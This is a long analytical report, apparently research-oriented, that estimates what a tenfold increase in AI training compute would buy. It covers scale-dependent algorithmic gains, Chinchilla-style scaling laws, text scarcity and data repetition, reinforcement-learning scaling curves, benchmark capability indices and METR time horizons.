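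Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the size of recent models and added the other innovations. In the first version of their paper, the total gain exceeded 20,000-fold at 1e23 FLOP, or about 2.2-fold a year. In the revision, it is 3,360-fold for a typical notable model of 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. Two changes account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. One is the move from LSTMs to Transformers. The other is the discovery in 2022 that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on, a mistake that reduces efficiency more in larger runs.

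### What scale-dependent gains do to the estimate

Byrnes imagines that developers switch to the Transformer in 2018 and never improve their software again, but keep making larger runs. Because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, a researcher using the standard method would still report software progress every year after 2018. A tenfold jump in compute would bring as much progress as an ordinary 18 months, since larger runs would be the only source of progress. The simple formula would give less than 18 months, because it would count the Transformer's growing advantage as progress that comes only with time.

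Actual progress lies somewhere between this history and one in which all software progress comes from new ideas. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the first version of the Gundlach results to separate the gains from larger runs from those due to new ideas. It gives an efficiency gain of 21,400-fold with compute growing as it did from 2017 to 2025, compared with 155-fold with compute fixed at 1e18 FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, larger runs therefore account for about half of the measured software progress (own arithmetic).

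A tenfold larger run would also bring that half. The jump then equals 18.4 months of progress, the time compute takes to grow tenfold at 4.5-fold a year, multiplied by the share of all progress that comes from larger runs, including the software progress they bring. The table shows the result under three assumptions (own arithmetic).

| Share of software progress that comes from larger runs | Software improves 3x a year | Software improves 10x a year |
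|---|---|---|
| None (the simple formula) | 10.6 months | 7.3 months |
| Half | 14.5 months | 12.8 months |
| All | 18.4 months | 18.4 months |

The share therefore matters about as much as the rate of software progress itself, but a share measured against the LSTM may not apply to a project that starts with 2026 software. Gundlach and colleagues compare a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the model for each piece of text, with two older designs. The efficiency of these models rises about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but does not rise at all relative to ordinary Transformers, assuming the newer design gives a constant twofold saving over them.

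A tenfold run gets an extra benefit only if the advantage of current methods over the ones they replaced grows with compute. Some evidence suggests it does. Forethought cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models that put the compute saving at 7-fold for 1e22 FLOP in one and 20-fold for 1e20 FLOP in the other. In both, the saving grows with compute. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which produced the reasoning models, also works poorly on small models, because a model has to solve some problems before a developer can reward it for solving them. But nobody has measured how the benefit changes with scale at the frontier.

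Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either the level of algorithms or the level of compute, whichever is lower. If algorithms are far ahead of compute, a tenfold larger run raises capability a hundredfold, because it also makes use of methods that smaller runs could not. If compute is ahead, the same run raises capability only tenfold, as in the simple formula. A sudden jump in compute is therefore worth more when developers already have methods that their current runs are too small to exploit.

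### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The Gundlach experiments were tiny by current standards. The final runs took three days on eight older Nvidia chips. The LSTM runs stayed below 1e17 FLOP, so a claim about 1e23 FLOP extrapolates the measured curve about a millionfold. Training Grok 4 took 5e26 FLOP, several thousand times more than 1e23.

Small errors in the slopes grow when extrapolated this far. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two slopes by 25 percent in either direction, holding the result measured at 1e16 FLOP fixed, the total gain for 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The yearly rate varies less, from 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold (own arithmetic, over 11 years). In every case, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

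The comparison may also understate how well LSTMs can perform. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but very few have tried to do the same for LSTMs. With better settings, the LSTM's curve might be steeper and the gap smaller, but no developer has a reason to train an LSTM at 1e23 FLOP to find out.

The experiments also include no innovations after 2023 and don't cover post-training or changes in data. They are good evidence that some algorithms help more in larger runs, but much weaker evidence for how much a run of 5e27 FLOP would gain from this effect.

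### If better data drives the progress

Some researchers think most software progress comes from data. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often machine-written text, tailored to the tasks they care about. Millidge also sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more, for instance in reinforcement learning. Ho finds the argument plausible, partly because capabilities improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and gains that depend on larger runs cannot easily explain that improvement.

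Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by training small models on combinations of old and new methods. They used one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. At 1e19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed 12-fold, while switching recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Switching both reduced it 1.57-fold a year, which would make a tenfold step worth 14 months (own arithmetic). Patel and Han expect their rate to be too low for the frontier because they left out reinforcement learning, machine-written data and gains that appear only in larger runs.

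If software progress comes mainly from better data, a tenfold run does not get the extra benefit that scale-dependent algorithms would give it. Developers improve data by filtering it, paying experts to write it and building practice tasks for reinforcement learning. This work takes time, so a project with ten times the compute in December 2026 would still have the data of December 2026. In that case, the simple formula would be correct to exclude software progress from the step.

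The step could even be worth less than the formula gives. Patel and Han suggest that careful filtering helps small models most, because they have little room for useless material. A large model can absorb more low-quality text, and strict filtering may leave so little text that the model has to be trained on the same pages dozens of times. Forethought cites a study that found filtering less useful as compute increased, until not filtering at all worked best. If so, a tenfold larger run would lose some of the savings that better filtering gave smaller ones.

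## What scaling laws predict for a run ten times larger

To predict how good a model trained with ten times the compute would be, developers usually start from a scaling law, a formula that they fit to many small training runs and extend to a larger one. The best-known scaling laws cover pretraining and predict a model's loss, which is its average error in guessing the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text. They hold software fixed, so they suit a project that makes the tenfold jump with existing methods.

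### How the formula turns compute into loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They then fitted this formula to the final losses:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because it could not predict exactly which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the loss from the model being too small to hold every pattern in language, and the third is the loss from training it on too little text. These two terms together are the reducible loss.

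Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. With ten times the compute, a developer can multiply N and D by any two factors whose product is ten.

To find the best pair, suppose the developer makes the model 1 percent larger and cuts the text by 1 percent, which leaves compute unchanged. The model term falls by about 0.34 percent and the text term rises by about 0.28 percent. At the best split the two changes cancel out, so 0.34 times the model term equals 0.28 times the text term. This holds for a run of any size, which means that both terms have to shrink by the same factor as compute grows. If the model grows by a factor n and the text by a factor d, then:

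n × d = 10 and n^0.34 = d^0.28

With ten times the compute, the loss is lowest when the model is 2.8 times as large and trains on 3.5 times as much text. The part of the loss that depends on model size and the part that depends on the amount of text each shrink to 70 percent, so the reducible loss falls by 30 percent (own arithmetic). Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the best split in two other ways and found that model size and text should grow nearly equally, by about 3.2 times each. That split also cuts the reducible loss by 30 percent.

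"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its advice with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model four times larger but trained on less than a quarter as much text. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test.

### A worked example from 1e26 to 1e27 FLOP

The table applies the formula to a run of 1e26 FLOP and one ten times larger, each with the best split (own arithmetic).

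| | 1e26 FLOP | 1e27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 330 billion | 935 billion |
| Training tokens | 50 trillion | 178 trillion |
| Model term | 0.049 | 0.035 |
| Text term | 0.060 | 0.042 |
| Reducible loss | 0.109 | 0.077 |
| Total loss | 1.80 | 1.77 |

Total loss falls by less than 2 percent because most of it is irreducible. Another tenfold increase in compute would remove 30 percent of the remaining reducible loss and bring the total to 1.74.

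The example extends the formula far beyond the experiments behind it. In those that compared model sizes at a fixed budget, the largest budget was 3e21 FLOP, about 30,000 times less than the smaller run in the table. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed that the best model size grew more slowly at high compute than a simple power law implies, so the formula may still overestimate the best size for large models.

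### How much the answer depends on the fit

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.050, so a tenfold increase in compute cuts loss by 11 percent. That percentage applies to total loss because their formula has no floor, though they acknowledged that the trend must flatten eventually. It cannot be applied to the example above, because taking 11 percent off 1.80 would give 1.60, which is below Hoffmann and colleagues' floor.

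Kaplan and colleagues also advised spending most new compute on a larger model, so a tenfold increase in compute would mean 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly a model's parameters change during training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, which made training on less text look less effective than it was.

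Hoffmann and colleagues' own fit had a flaw too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and fitted the same formula again. The original software had stopped before it reached the best fit, because it averaged errors over the data points when it should have summed them. Rounding did further damage. The unrounded exponents are 0.3392 and 0.2849, and writing 0.28 for the second one inflates the text term by about 13 percent for a typical dataset. Their corrected formula is:

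L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The table compares what the three laws imply for a tenfold step (own arithmetic from the published constants).

| Law | Floor | Parameters | Training text | Fall in loss | Total loss, 1e26 to 1e27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | None | 5.4x | 1.9x | 11% of total | Not comparable |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 2.8x | 3.5x | 30% of reducible | 1.80 to 1.77 |
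| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 3.3x | 3.1x | 34% of reducible | 1.88 to 1.86 |

The original and corrected formulas predict similar falls in reducible loss but different amounts of training text. At 1e27 FLOP, the original gives 178 trillion tokens and the corrected one gives 50 trillion. The corrected formula is more reliable here because it implies about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla and that their other two methods support.

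For Gundlach and colleagues' small Transformers, the fall was only 19 percent rather than about 30 percent. Such percentages depend heavily on the fit's estimate of the loss floor. Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of the floor has a standard error of 0.03, which is about half the total reducible loss of 0.06 that their formula gives at 1e26 FLOP (own arithmetic).

### Why a small fall in loss can be a large gain in ability

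Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict. Any competent model can finish a common phrase or close a bracket, so extra compute does little to improve those predictions. Much of the improvement probably comes from the few tokens that depend on knowledge or reasoning, such as the result of a calculation, and these often determine whether an answer is right.

Small differences in loss also add up over a long text. If loss falls by 0.033 per token, the larger model assigns a real 1,000-token passage a probability more than 100 trillion times higher than the smaller model does (own arithmetic).

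For example, Chinchilla's loss on a collection of Wikipedia articles was about 4 percent lower than Gopher's (own arithmetic from the published scores). Hoffmann and colleagues warn that this comparison may overstate Chinchilla's advantage, because its larger training set could have included some of the test articles. Chinchilla also scored higher on the MMLU knowledge test (67.6 percent against 60.0) and on BIG-bench, a varied set of 62 tasks (65.1 percent against 54.4).

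The same two models show why a forecaster cannot predict the gain in ability from loss alone. The original formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, a difference of 0.057, or 19 percent of Gopher's reducible loss. Going from 1e26 to 1e27 FLOP lowers loss by less in absolute terms (0.033) but by more relative to reducible loss (30 percent). If ability depends on the absolute fall, the tenfold step brings a little over half of the improvement from Gopher to Chinchilla. If it depends on the relative fall, the step brings about one and a half times that improvement (own arithmetic). A scaling law for loss does not show which of the two ability depends on, so a forecaster also needs results from tests of ability.

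### Whether there is enough text

The predicted fall in loss assumes that the developer can find about three times as much text of the same quality. The 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the web pages indexed by search engines hold about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It estimates that developers could use 10 to 40 percent of this after removing duplicates and poor material. A middle value for the usable text is about 100 trillion tokens (own arithmetic).

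*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of only 3 percent a year in the supply of web text, while the compute developers use for pretraining quadruples each year.

The table shows how much text training runs of various sizes would need and how many passes through 100 trillion tokens that would take (own arithmetic). The second row is the run size for December 2026 on a trend of fivefold yearly growth.

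| Run | FLOP | Tokens needed, 20 per parameter | Passes | Tokens needed, 100 per parameter | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5e26 | 41 trillion | 0.4 | 91 trillion | 0.9 |
| Leading firm, on trend | 5e27 | 130 trillion | 1.3 | 290 trillion | 2.9 |
| Project with a tenfold step | 5e28 | 410 trillion | 4.1 | 910 trillion | 9.1 |
| Berg and Ho's largest project | 2e29 | 820 trillion | 8.2 | 1,830 trillion | 18 |

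The two ratios reflect different aims. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed budget. Developers with many customers often train a smaller model on more text, because it is cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues consider five times the usual ratio a reasonable choice for such developers. A government project with few users could stay closer to 20.

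Even at 20 tokens per parameter, the project would need about as much text as exists. Villalobos and colleagues estimate the effective stock at around 400 trillion tokens after filtering and repeated use. They expect training runs growing at the ordinary rate to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, when runs reach about 5e28 FLOP. A tenfold jump from the trend value for December 2026 would reach that size immediately.

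### What repeating the text costs

Developers can train on the same text more than once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to measure how repetition affects performance. They trained one model with 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion tokens without repetition, and another of the same size on four passes over 44 billion tokens. The second model's final loss was only 0.5 percent higher. The benefit of further repetition fell quickly after about 16 passes.

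The whole tenfold step in the worked example lowers total loss by less than 2 percent, so a penalty of half a percent would cancel about a quarter of the gain if it stayed that size for a much larger model (own arithmetic). The penalty would probably be smaller, since in Muennighoff and colleagues' formula four passes over the same text are worth about 3.7 passes of fresh text.

More recent work suggests that repeated text loses more of its value. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared each run on repeated text both with a single pass over the same text and with a run of equal compute on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. Tokens in later passes were worth less, and their value fell fastest for models with little text per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, the average repeated token was worth half as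 much as a fresh one after about five and a half passes.

In another set of experiments, Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens. After four passes, a repeated token was worth between 0.59 and 0.81 of a fresh one, with lower values for larger models. If those figures held for the project in the table, its tenfold increase in compute would lower loss only as much as an increase of about 7 to 8.5 times would with unlimited text (own arithmetic, using Besiroglu and colleagues' formula). But Chai and Xiong's main experiments stopped at 361 million parameters, and the project's model would be tens of thousands of times larger.

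How much the text shortage reduces the time gained depends on whether the leading firm finds enough fresh text by 2028. If it did, the tenfold jump would equal 15 to 17 months of compute growth at 4.5-fold a year, down from 18. If it found none, it would face the same shortage when it reached 5e28 FLOP. Both the project's model and the firm's later one would then be worse than the scaling law predicts, so the project would still be 18 months ahead in compute (own arithmetic).

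### Training with plenty of compute and too little text

A project with ten times the compute and no new text would face a problem that researchers have studied closely since 2025. According to *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a developer can spend the extra compute on more passes over the same text, a larger model or a change in regularisation (methods that stop a model from memorising its training text).

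Researchers disagree about how to balance passes over the data against model size. Muennighoff and colleagues favour increasing the number of passes slightly faster than the number of parameters. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They add a memorisation penalty to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the ratio of parameters to unique tokens, and beyond some point more passes do harm.

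Lovelace and colleagues then trained the model that each law predicts to be best. For 500 million tokens and 2e19 FLOP, that was a model of 700 million parameters trained for ten passes under the Chinchilla law, and one of 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes under their own. The larger model reached a perplexity of 17.7, against 20.4 for the smaller one (perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better). Chai and Xiong take a middle position and would increase parameters and passes together until loss stops improving, which happened at five to six passes in their small runs. The dispute matters most for developers who want 100 tokens per parameter, because a tenfold run would then need nine passes.

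All these limits depend on the training recipe. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. With the usual recipe, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. They then increased weight decay to as much as 30 times the usual strength, and larger models improved steadily again. Weight decay is a form of regularisation that keeps parameters small. Lovelace and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in it cut their memorisation penalty by about 70 percent.

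Kim and colleagues improved results further by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. They estimate that an ordinary training recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the combined methods. Distilling a group of eight models into one small model kept 83 percent of the benefit of averaging.

This work is encouraging for a project with spare chips, but the 5.17-fold figure compares what each recipe would achieve with infinite compute. A project with ten times the compute would get only part of that gain. A frontier run could also use about half a million times more text than the experiments did, although Kim and colleagues' projections suggest that the advantage persists with more text.

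### Other places to find text

A merged project might have access to text that no single company can use. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and similar platforms hold about a quadrillion tokens that search engines cannot reach, and that messaging services hold a similar amount. Using all of it would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. They doubt that developers will, because it would violate users' privacy, the text is probably low quality, and it is scattered among rival companies, which is the only one of these problems a merger could solve.

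Paying people to write would cost too much even for a government. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Those wages would roughly equal the Apollo-scale budget that Berg and Ho assume for chips.

Some researchers consider text written by models a promising source of additional training data. In 2024 OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Repeatedly training on such text can make a model's output more uniform and less realistic, but it works well where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics, programming and games. In those fields developers can also use reinforcement learning, which needs problems and a way to check answers but no solutions written by people.

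### Reinforcement learning follows a different curve

Reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for correct solutions, used to take little compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 3.75 percent as much compute for this stage of R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, as for pretraining. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. If pretraining compute stayed the same, two tenfold increases from DeepSeek's share would bring reinforcement learning to almost four times the compute of pretraining (own arithmetic).

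Khatri and colleagues measured how the share of problems a model solves rises with compute, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

R0 is the success rate before reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches as compute grows. C is the compute spent, Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

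In the largest test, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. With the best recipe, the curve's ceiling was a 61% success rate, so even unlimited training of that kind would leave the model failing about two in five attempts at similar problems.

Each tenfold increase in pretraining compute cuts reducible loss by the same percentage. In reinforcement learning, the gain from a tenfold increase depends on how much compute the developer was already using. The figures in the table are this report's own calculations and assume that B equals 2, close to the 2.01 that Khatri and colleagues found for their recipe in shorter runs.

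| Compute before the step, as a multiple of Cmid | Share of possible gain before | Share after ten times more compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 90% |
| 1 | 50% | 99% |
| 3 | 90% | 99.9% |

A tenfold increase in compute would help a project a great deal if it started at a tenth of its curve's midpoint, but hardly at all if it started at three times the midpoint. Outsiders do not know where the leading firms are on their curves.

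But each curve describes one model, one set of problems and one recipe, and changing any of them can move the ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues trained a much larger mixture-of-experts model, it had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and overtook it using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Larger batches of problems also raised the ceiling, as did letting the model write longer answers, though longer answers slowed progress at first. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A project could therefore use extra compute to raise the ceiling as well as to approach it.

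### How firm the ceiling is

The 100,000 GPU-hour test was large for published research but small by commercial standards, since a cluster of 100,000 chips could do the same work in an hour. It also checked a prediction over only a doubling of compute, much less than a tenfold increase.

Two studies from 2026 give reasons to doubt the estimated ceilings. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* fits two curves to the same results, an S-curve with a ceiling and a curve that rises by a fixed amount for every tenfold increase in compute, and both fit the observed range well. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* explains that the S-curve flattens only after very long training, so a shorter run cannot reveal where the ceiling is. Without knowing the ceiling, a forecaster cannot tell whether another tenfold increase would bring a large gain or a small one.

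By contrast, *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports a more stable estimate for a system that creates its own practice problems while learning to prove theorems. Randomly dropping half of the data points changed the fitted ceiling by only 1.1 percent. This tests the fit only within the observed range, and the true ceiling cannot be observed.

The shape of the curve may also vary from task to task. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tests scaling laws at 10 to 100 times the compute used to fit them. Their predictions were accurate, but in the computer game Craftax the best achievable performance did not follow one simple law throughout training. The study therefore argues against expecting any given task to follow a scaling law.

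Pretraining still matters for what reinforcement learning can achieve. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* finds that a model's pretraining loss predicts its success rate after substantial reinforcement learning better than its success rate before reinforcement learning does. A drop in loss that barely improves the pretrained model's answers could therefore still lead to a higher success rate after reinforcement learning.

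This affects how a project should divide its compute. Suppose the leading firm splits a run evenly between pretraining and reinforcement learning. A project with ten times the total could multiply both by ten and get a better pretrained model, probably with a higher ceiling. Or it could leave pretraining unchanged and multiply reinforcement learning by 19 (own arithmetic), which would avoid the shortage of text but keep the old model's ceiling. Khatri and colleagues leave to future work a law that would cover pretraining compute, model size and reinforcement learning data together. Until researchers have one that holds at the frontier, the predicted 30 percent cut in reducible loss applies only to a tenfold increase in pretraining.

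## What a tenfold step buys on capability measures and what past large runs bought

A scaling law predicts how much a larger training run will lower a model's prediction error, but not what the model will be able to do. Researchers can estimate the effect on capabilities by comparing models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same methods. One such comparison scores models on many benchmarks, and another measures the length of the tasks they can complete. In both, a tenfold jump in training compute is equivalent to between four and eleven months of total progress, depending mostly on how fast frontier models are improving.

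### How 38 benchmarks become one score

A single benchmark covers only part of the range of ability. Weak models get almost nothing right on it and strong ones get almost everything right, so it cannot show how far GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-2. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines 38 benchmarks with one equation:

score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

S is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. Each model has one capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability.

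The data are 1,324 scores from 179 models, each tested on at least four benchmarks. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce those scores. Two models can be compared even if they share no benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on. Only differences in capability affect the scores, so the scale needs a fixed point. Ho, Denain and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older benchmark of common sense, a difficulty of zero and a slope of one. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

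Capability rises almost linearly with time and with the logarithm of training compute, even though the equation contains neither dates nor compute.

Epoch AI applies the same approach to newer data in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit on the original scale is about 24 index points (own arithmetic).

A single number hides differences between models. For example, Anthropic's models do better on coding than their overall capability predicts, and worse on tests with images. High scores also do not guarantee useful work. In a November 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, six models attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of them, including the two models at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

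### What ten times the compute adds to the score

To separate compute from software, Ho, Denain and colleagues write a model's capability as:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, k is the gain from compute and b is the quality of the software. Within a family of models that share algorithms and data, b stays the same, so a plot of capability against compute gives k. Three families, all from Meta and with four models each, had enough data, and their average k is 0.168. Since ln 10 is 2.303, ten times the compute raises capability by 0.168 × 2.303, or 0.39 units.

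That is about two-thirds of the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. On a benchmark with a slope of one, it would raise a score from 50 to 60 percent, or from 90 to 93 percent (own arithmetic).

Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year over the whole period, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A fit that allows one change of pace places it in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The table converts the tenfold step into months of progress at the average pace and at the faster pace since April 2024 (own arithmetic).

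| Family | k | Gain from 10x compute | Months at 0.55 a year | Months at 0.689 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.41 | 9.0 | 7.2 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Average | 0.168 | 0.39 | 8.4 | 6.7 |

The average of 8.4 months matches the corrected formula's result when software improves sixfold a year. The sixfold rate comes from the same k and the same models, so the match is not independent confirmation. Both calculations split a yearly gain of 0.55 units into about 0.25 from compute growing 4.5-fold and 0.30 from software.

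The estimate of k rests on only twelve models. Adding Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, a family of distilled models, barely changes the average. Fitting one line through every model with a known compute figure would use more data, but it would make k too high. Newer models have both more compute and better software, so k would include some of the gains from software.

### Signs that the gain shrinks for stronger models

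The formula assumes that every tenfold increase adds the same amount. This can be checked against the index scores Epoch AI publishes for individual models. An average k of 0.168 corresponds to about 9 index points per tenfold step, ranging from roughly 7 to 11 across the three families (own arithmetic).

Llama 2 offers the cleanest comparison because Meta trained its 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions on the same amount of text, so the larger one took ten times the compute. The larger version scored 113.6, about 15 points above the smaller version's 98.4. Both were weak models even in 2023, and the margins of error on their scores range from 4 to 9 points.

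Llama 3.1 reaches further up the scale. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, again on the same text, raised the index score by 10 points, or almost 11 points per tenfold increase in compute. Going from 70 billion to 405 billion added only 3.5 points, or less than 5 per tenfold increase (own arithmetic). The intervals of the two larger models overlap, so the second rate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

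A pair of models from 2026 gives a similar figure. Qwen 3.5 Plus uses 17 billion parameters for each token and Qwen 3.5 Flash uses 3 billion. Plus scored 3.2 points higher. If Alibaba trained both on the same amount of text, Plus took 5.7 times the compute, which implies a gain of about 4 points for a tenfold step (own arithmetic). The comparison probably understates the effect of compute, because developers often train their small models on the outputs of larger ones.

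If the true gain at the frontier is 4 or 5 points instead of 9, a tenfold step is worth about half as many months. The evidence for this smaller gain is weak but consistent, and nobody has published a family of models near the frontier that would confirm or refute it. Meta reported 3.8e25 FLOP for the largest Llama 3.1 model. A run ten times above the trend in December 2026 would use about 5e28 FLOP, more than a thousand times as much.

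### What ten times the compute does to task length

Index points have no natural meaning, so many forecasters prefer the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, introduced this measure in 2025. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives it a 50 percent chance of success.

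A time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work without help. Models usually finish the tasks much faster than people do. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is one that a capable newcomer could do in two hours, though someone who already knew the project might finish sooner. Horizons also differ widely between fields, and models do worse on tasks messier than METR's.

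*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how the time horizon depends on training compute when software stays the same, by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The Llama horizons come from METR's tasks, run less carefully than METR normally runs them, and the Qwen horizons are inferred from scores on other benchmarks.

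They found an elasticity of 0.454, so 1 percent more compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.454 percent. Ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by 10 to the power 0.454, or 2.8. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes in METR's January 2026 estimates, so a model trained with the same methods and ten times the compute would reach about 10 hours (own arithmetic).

A factor of 2.8 is one and a half doublings, so the number of months it represents depends on how quickly horizons double. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks. The table converts the step to months at METR's original doubling rate and at the newer ones (own arithmetic).

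| Trend | Doubling time | Months for a tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, rounded | 7 months | 10.6 |
| 2019 to 2025, exact figure | 196 days | 9.7 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.5 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 4.4 |

An often quoted doubling time of four months gives 6 months of progress. The 89-day doubling time is the most recent of METR's figures in the table and describes the period of reasoning models, so it is the most relevant to a step made now. It is also the least certain, because it covers the fewest models.

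An elasticity of 0.454 is hard to reconcile with horizons that double every 89 days. On a logarithmic scale, horizon growth equals the elasticity multiplied by the growth of effective compute. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, software efficiency would have to rise more than a hundredfold a year to produce that doubling time (own arithmetic), well above almost every published estimate. If software efficiency instead improves tenfold a year, which is Ho's guess, the elasticity would have to be about 0.75. A tenfold step in compute would then multiply the horizon by 5.6 and be worth 7.3 months. The elasticity of today's reasoning models may therefore be higher than that of the older models in the experiment, and 4.4 months is probably too low. Alternatively, developers may have trained their models heavily on the kind of programming tasks METR uses, so that horizons have grown faster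 than general ability.

### How well the elasticity is known

Whitfill and colleagues fitted one slope to 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. The line explained 91 percent of the variation within each group of models, but the largest models fell below it. One reason may be that Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the small models got far more text per parameter than the large ones, which is an inefficient use of compute.

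To correct for this, they used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to calculate the least compute that could have reached each model's loss. With these figures, the line explained 95 percent of the variation. The elasticity of 0.454 comes from this second fit, so it applies to a developer who divides extra compute well between model size and text.

A curve whose slope declines with compute explained 97 percent of the variation, which Whitfill and colleagues regard as weak evidence of diminishing returns. If returns do diminish, a tenfold step from the 2026 frontier might multiply the horizon by less than 2.8.

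The benchmark score gives a higher figure. Across models in both datasets, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that each unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by 40, so the 0.39 units from a tenfold step would multiply it by 4.2. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of model family. With Llama 3.1's lower slope, the same conversion gives a factor of 2.8 (own arithmetic).

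Measurement error affects horizons more than doubling times. The interval around GPT-5's 214-minute horizon runs from 117 to 480 minutes, a ratio of about four, so a single pair of measurements could easily fail to show a step that multiplied the horizon by 2.8. METR's task set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR has timed people on only five of them and relies on estimates for the rest. METR (2026) also corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to about a fifth.

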